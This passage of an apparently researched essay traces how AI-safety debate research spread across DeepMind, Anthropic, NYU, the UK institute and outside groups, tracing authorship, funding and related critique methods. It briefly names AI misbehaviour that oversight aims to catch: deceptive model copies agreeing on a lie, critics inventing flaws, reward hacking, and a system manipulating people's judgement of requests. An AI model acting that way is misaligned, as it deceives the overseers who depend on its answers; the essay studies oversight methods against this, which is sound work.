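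The Buenos Aires group is more independent. Its 17 authors work at universities and institutes in Argentina, Italy, Spain and France, among other places. A Brazilian centre for AI governance and a programme called Kairos Pathfinder funded them, and a Swiss group, Zurich AI Safety, gave them credits for using Anthropic's models. Carro and several of the same colleagues had already published another debate paper in 2025, about whether AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe.

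Carro and colleagues were independent of Irving in their staff, funding and methods, but he had helped to raise the question they studied. They credit the idea of using several judges to a list of research problems that he posted in August 2025 and to the UK institute's own version of it. They also set out to answer four questions about juries from a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris and two others, and Voudouris had written another paper with Irving that year.

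It's too early to learn much from the work published since Irving left government. DeepMind's training paper came out in August 2026, and Carro's and Li's in October, but research like this takes months, so the work may have begun before he left. Carro's reference list shows that the group was consulting Irving's agenda on 4 May. His departure from DeepMind is a better test of whether debate research depends on him, because more time has passed. Debate research there has grown since he left.

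### Anthropic, Irving and Brown-Cohen

Bowman's career makes NYU look less independent. He writes on his university page that since his leave began in 2022, he has spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic while still advising research at NYU. In a talk a few weeks after the main NYU trial came out, he described the work as a joint agenda with Anthropic and credited his Anthropic colleague Tamera Lanham with helping to write it up. Bowman's 2022 paper on scalable oversight had 46 authors, including Amodei and Askell. Irving, Christiano and Barnes commented on a draft of the NYU trial paper.

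None of this shows that Amodei promoted debate. Being one of 46 authors is a weak connection, and Bowman's version of the method drew on published work by several people. Anthropic probably mattered more for its resources, since Radhakrishnan could train Claude 2 to debate when few academics had access to a model that good.

The case for dependence on the original team is stronger for theoretical work. Irving co-wrote the 2023 and 2025 theorems, and nearly all later theory starts from one or the other. But Brown-Cohen also co-wrote both and has become at least as important to the field. Since 2023, Brown-Cohen has been an author on six of the listed works and Irving on four. Three of Brown-Cohen's six were written without Irving: DeepMind's two experimental papers and the October 2026 protocol. Brown-Cohen is also the only listed author who has worked on both the main theorems and DeepMind's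 debate training.

This makes debate less dependent on Irving, but partly by making it dependent on Brown-Cohen, who is an author of all four listed papers since 2023 that prove new results about which questions debate can settle. The group working with the two of them has grown, however. The February 2026 paper on the judge's reading added mathematicians and computer scientists from Haifa and Rutgers, and the October protocol has four authors, three of them at universities in Texas and California. A debate paper by these newer collaborators without Irving or Brown-Cohen would be better evidence of independent uptake than anything on the list so far.

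Arcadia Alignment's link is harder to establish because the group names its outside mentors only as Simon and Jacob. Its *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* appeared on the forum LessWrong under Simon Marshall's account. He is probably the Simon C. Marshall at the UK institute who had co-written the paper on the judge's reading with Irving a few months earlier. Jacob could be Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case sketch, but the post doesn't give a surname. At least one mentor had therefore probably worked with Irving, which may explain why a new group chose debate. The connection doesn't seem to have influenced the findings, since the group's first result was that making the critic more adversarial brought no measurable benefit.

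### Two methods called debate

A search for "debate" in papers about language models would find far more than these 28 works. Many of the others follow *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This method has a different purpose, which is to get better answers from existing models. It involves no weaker judge to convince and doesn't train the models on who wins.

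*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* classes these methods separately, as group discussion followed by a majority vote. The distinction matters for safety because copies of a deceptive model could immediately agree on a lie in a discussion that ends in a vote. The zero-sum game in debate is meant to prevent this. The popularity of such discussions is therefore not evidence that people have taken up the safety proposal.

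The two lines of research have begun to mix, though. Carro and colleagues use panels of AI judges for the game from the 2018 proposal, but they borrowed their way of weighting the panels' votes by confidence from a 2024 method in which models hold a "round-table conference". *Towards scalable oversight with collaborative multi-agent debate in error detection* (2025), by Chen, Niu and colleagues, shares the originators' goal, but its debaters work together, so it is better to count it as uptake of the problem than of their solution.

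### Critics without a contest

OpenAI's critic models are more closely related to debate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques that help people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal cite both as support for their own finding that a single critique provides most of the benefit, and note that such critics sometimes invent problems. They also cite the 2022 paper's finding that larger models are better critics but give answers that are harder to criticise, which could matter for debate.

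These systems have a critic and someone who reads the critique, but no zero-sum game, because the critic isn't competing with a model that is learning to defeat it. OpenAI seems to have kept only part of debate's structure. The systems are still connected to debate through shared researchers. Long Ouyang, one of the four main researchers on OpenAI's physics debates, co-wrote the 2022 paper. Harri Edwards, who co-wrote a 2024 OpenAI paper on training models to write solutions that a small verifier can check, later worked on debate training at DeepMind.

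Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models in mathematics by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the critique. Li and colleagues call this a "debate-like training protocol" and cite it as an example of large-scale training. It resembles debate's sequence of proposal, critique and rebuttal, but the second reviewer's job is to find out whether an objection is sound, whereas a debater is rewarded for defeating the objection even if it is sound.

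Debate is getting harder to distinguish from critique training. DeepMind's main 2026 experiment used one solution and one critique, so an outsider reading a transcript might not be able to tell it from critique training. The only difference is that the experiment used zero-sum rewards.

No laboratory is known to have said that it trains its released models by debate. Kenton and colleagues present their debate training as a research experiment. They also describe it as the first evidence that this kind of training reduces reward hacking when an AI judge supplies the reward, which suggests that their own company wasn't already relying on it. Arcadia Alignment writes only that laboratories are "increasingly likely" to train with methods like debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believed companies had for some time been training models on another model's verdict about their work, but he hadn't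 been at a company during that period and wasn't certain. That method has a judge but no opponent. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so one could be using debate without saying so.

### Why the idea spread

The most obvious explanation is that language models became good enough to argue. OpenAI had to use people in 2019, and Bowman said in his 2023 talk that models could "just barely" manage such a task nine months earlier. Every listed experiment in which models debate in words dates from 2023 or later. The timing fits well, but research on language models of every kind grew quickly in those years, so debate might have gained researchers anyway. And although models could argue by then, Michael was still saying in late 2024 that they weren't very good at debating or judging.

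Public test data only partly explains the independent uptake. At least eight of the listed works use QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that Bowman's group released at the end of 2021. Four of these works came from the same group, and two more involved Bowman or his Anthropic colleagues. The other two are Google DeepMind's 2024 test and Guan and Hou's paper. Other outside researchers mostly chose programming problems, puzzles or mathematics, where a program can check the answers, or wrote their own questions. They needed easily obtained questions with known answers, which didn't have to come from QuALITY.

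Theorems gave outsiders something definite to improve or attack, but the one from 2018 attracted little outside theory for several years. Kovařík and Carey's is the only such work on the list before 2023. The tools for it already existed. Li and colleagues point out that complexity theorists had studied similar contests since 1981, and in 1997 had described rival provers who give a judge private information. In 2026, by contrast, at least four papers without Irving extended, tested or disputed the theory. The later theorems probably helped by allowing for debaters with limited computing power, which made them relevant to real systems and left clear gaps to fill. More theorists had also become interested in AI by then.

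Staff who changed jobs brought the idea to some of their new workplaces but not others. Irving took it to DeepMind and then to the UK institute. Pfau, whose paper lists both the institute and NYU as his affiliations, helped to plan debate research in government. But Amodei, Christiano, Askell and Barnes also left OpenAI, and none of them has written another of the listed works since. Employing someone who knows the method well is evidently not enough for an organisation to take it up.

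Grants came too late to explain most of the spread. UK AISI announced in 2025 that it wanted to "dramatically scale up" research on debate, and Pfau said in a talk that year that a new team would fund outside research as well as do its own. The Alignment Project announced its 60 awards only in February 2026, and none of the listed papers is known to have come from them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had support from Coefficient Giving, which also funds Irving's new organisation, but sharing a large funder with Irving is a weak tie. For now the institute's list of problems seems to have had more influence than its money, as the Buenos Aires group's choice of topic suggests.

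### The later history at NYU and Anthropic

NYU and Anthropic have produced less work on debate than would be expected if the method had lasted wherever people tried it. The most recent NYU paper on the list is Arnesen's, from 2024. The NYU group still exists, although sources disagree about who runs it. Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* lists him as its leader from 2022 to 2024, but NYU (2026) still named him in July 2026 as one of its three leaders, with He He and Mengye Ren. The news that month was that Microsoft had given the group $25,000 and chosen it for an alliance of outside teams that look for weaknesses in AI systems. The announcement doesn't mention debate, though there was no particular reason to include it.

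Michael's 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives reasons for moving on. He thought debate would need as much investment as companies already put into RLHF, including a great deal of human feedback, and that well-funded organisations were best placed to provide it. A university group could show the idea was promising but could hardly complete the work. DeepMind has since done the kind of training he had in mind, though with an AI judge instead of people.

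His other reason was that debate, even if it worked, would leave part of the problem unsolved. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a plan to cut a hospital's costs. An overseer with two good debaters might establish that the plan does what the request says. But the overseer can't see what the person meant by the request, and the person may not have thought through what they want either. Michael proposed experiments on this, called specification sandwiching. An AI system would help someone reflect on a request and rewrite it, and the test would be whether the person later thought the new version was better. He acknowledged that a system could manipulate people into thinking so. By 2024 Michael was "really excited" about something else, but he hasn't dropped debate completely, since Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal thank him for his advice.

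Anthropic's public work on debate also declined. Radhakrishnan's training runs in 2023 led to no larger published experiment, although he and Bowman worked on Khan's paper the following year. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to train debaters, and Radhakrishnan's was the only one they cited from Anthropic. Bowman had said in his talk that he wanted to see models debate GPQA, his group's set of very hard science questions, once they were capable of it. DeepMind tried this in 2024. Bowman's group at Anthropic now works on alignment and the welfare of AI systems, mainly on evaluation. The MATS page *Sam Bowman* lists red-teaming, deception and the control of untrusted models among his interests, but not debate.

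Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has published little on debate since 2024, while DeepMind, which Irving left, has published the most ambitious experiment. That is hard to explain if groups work on debate only when one of its originators is there to promote it. Anthropic may have continued in private, or may have tried debate again and found that it wasn't worth the effort.
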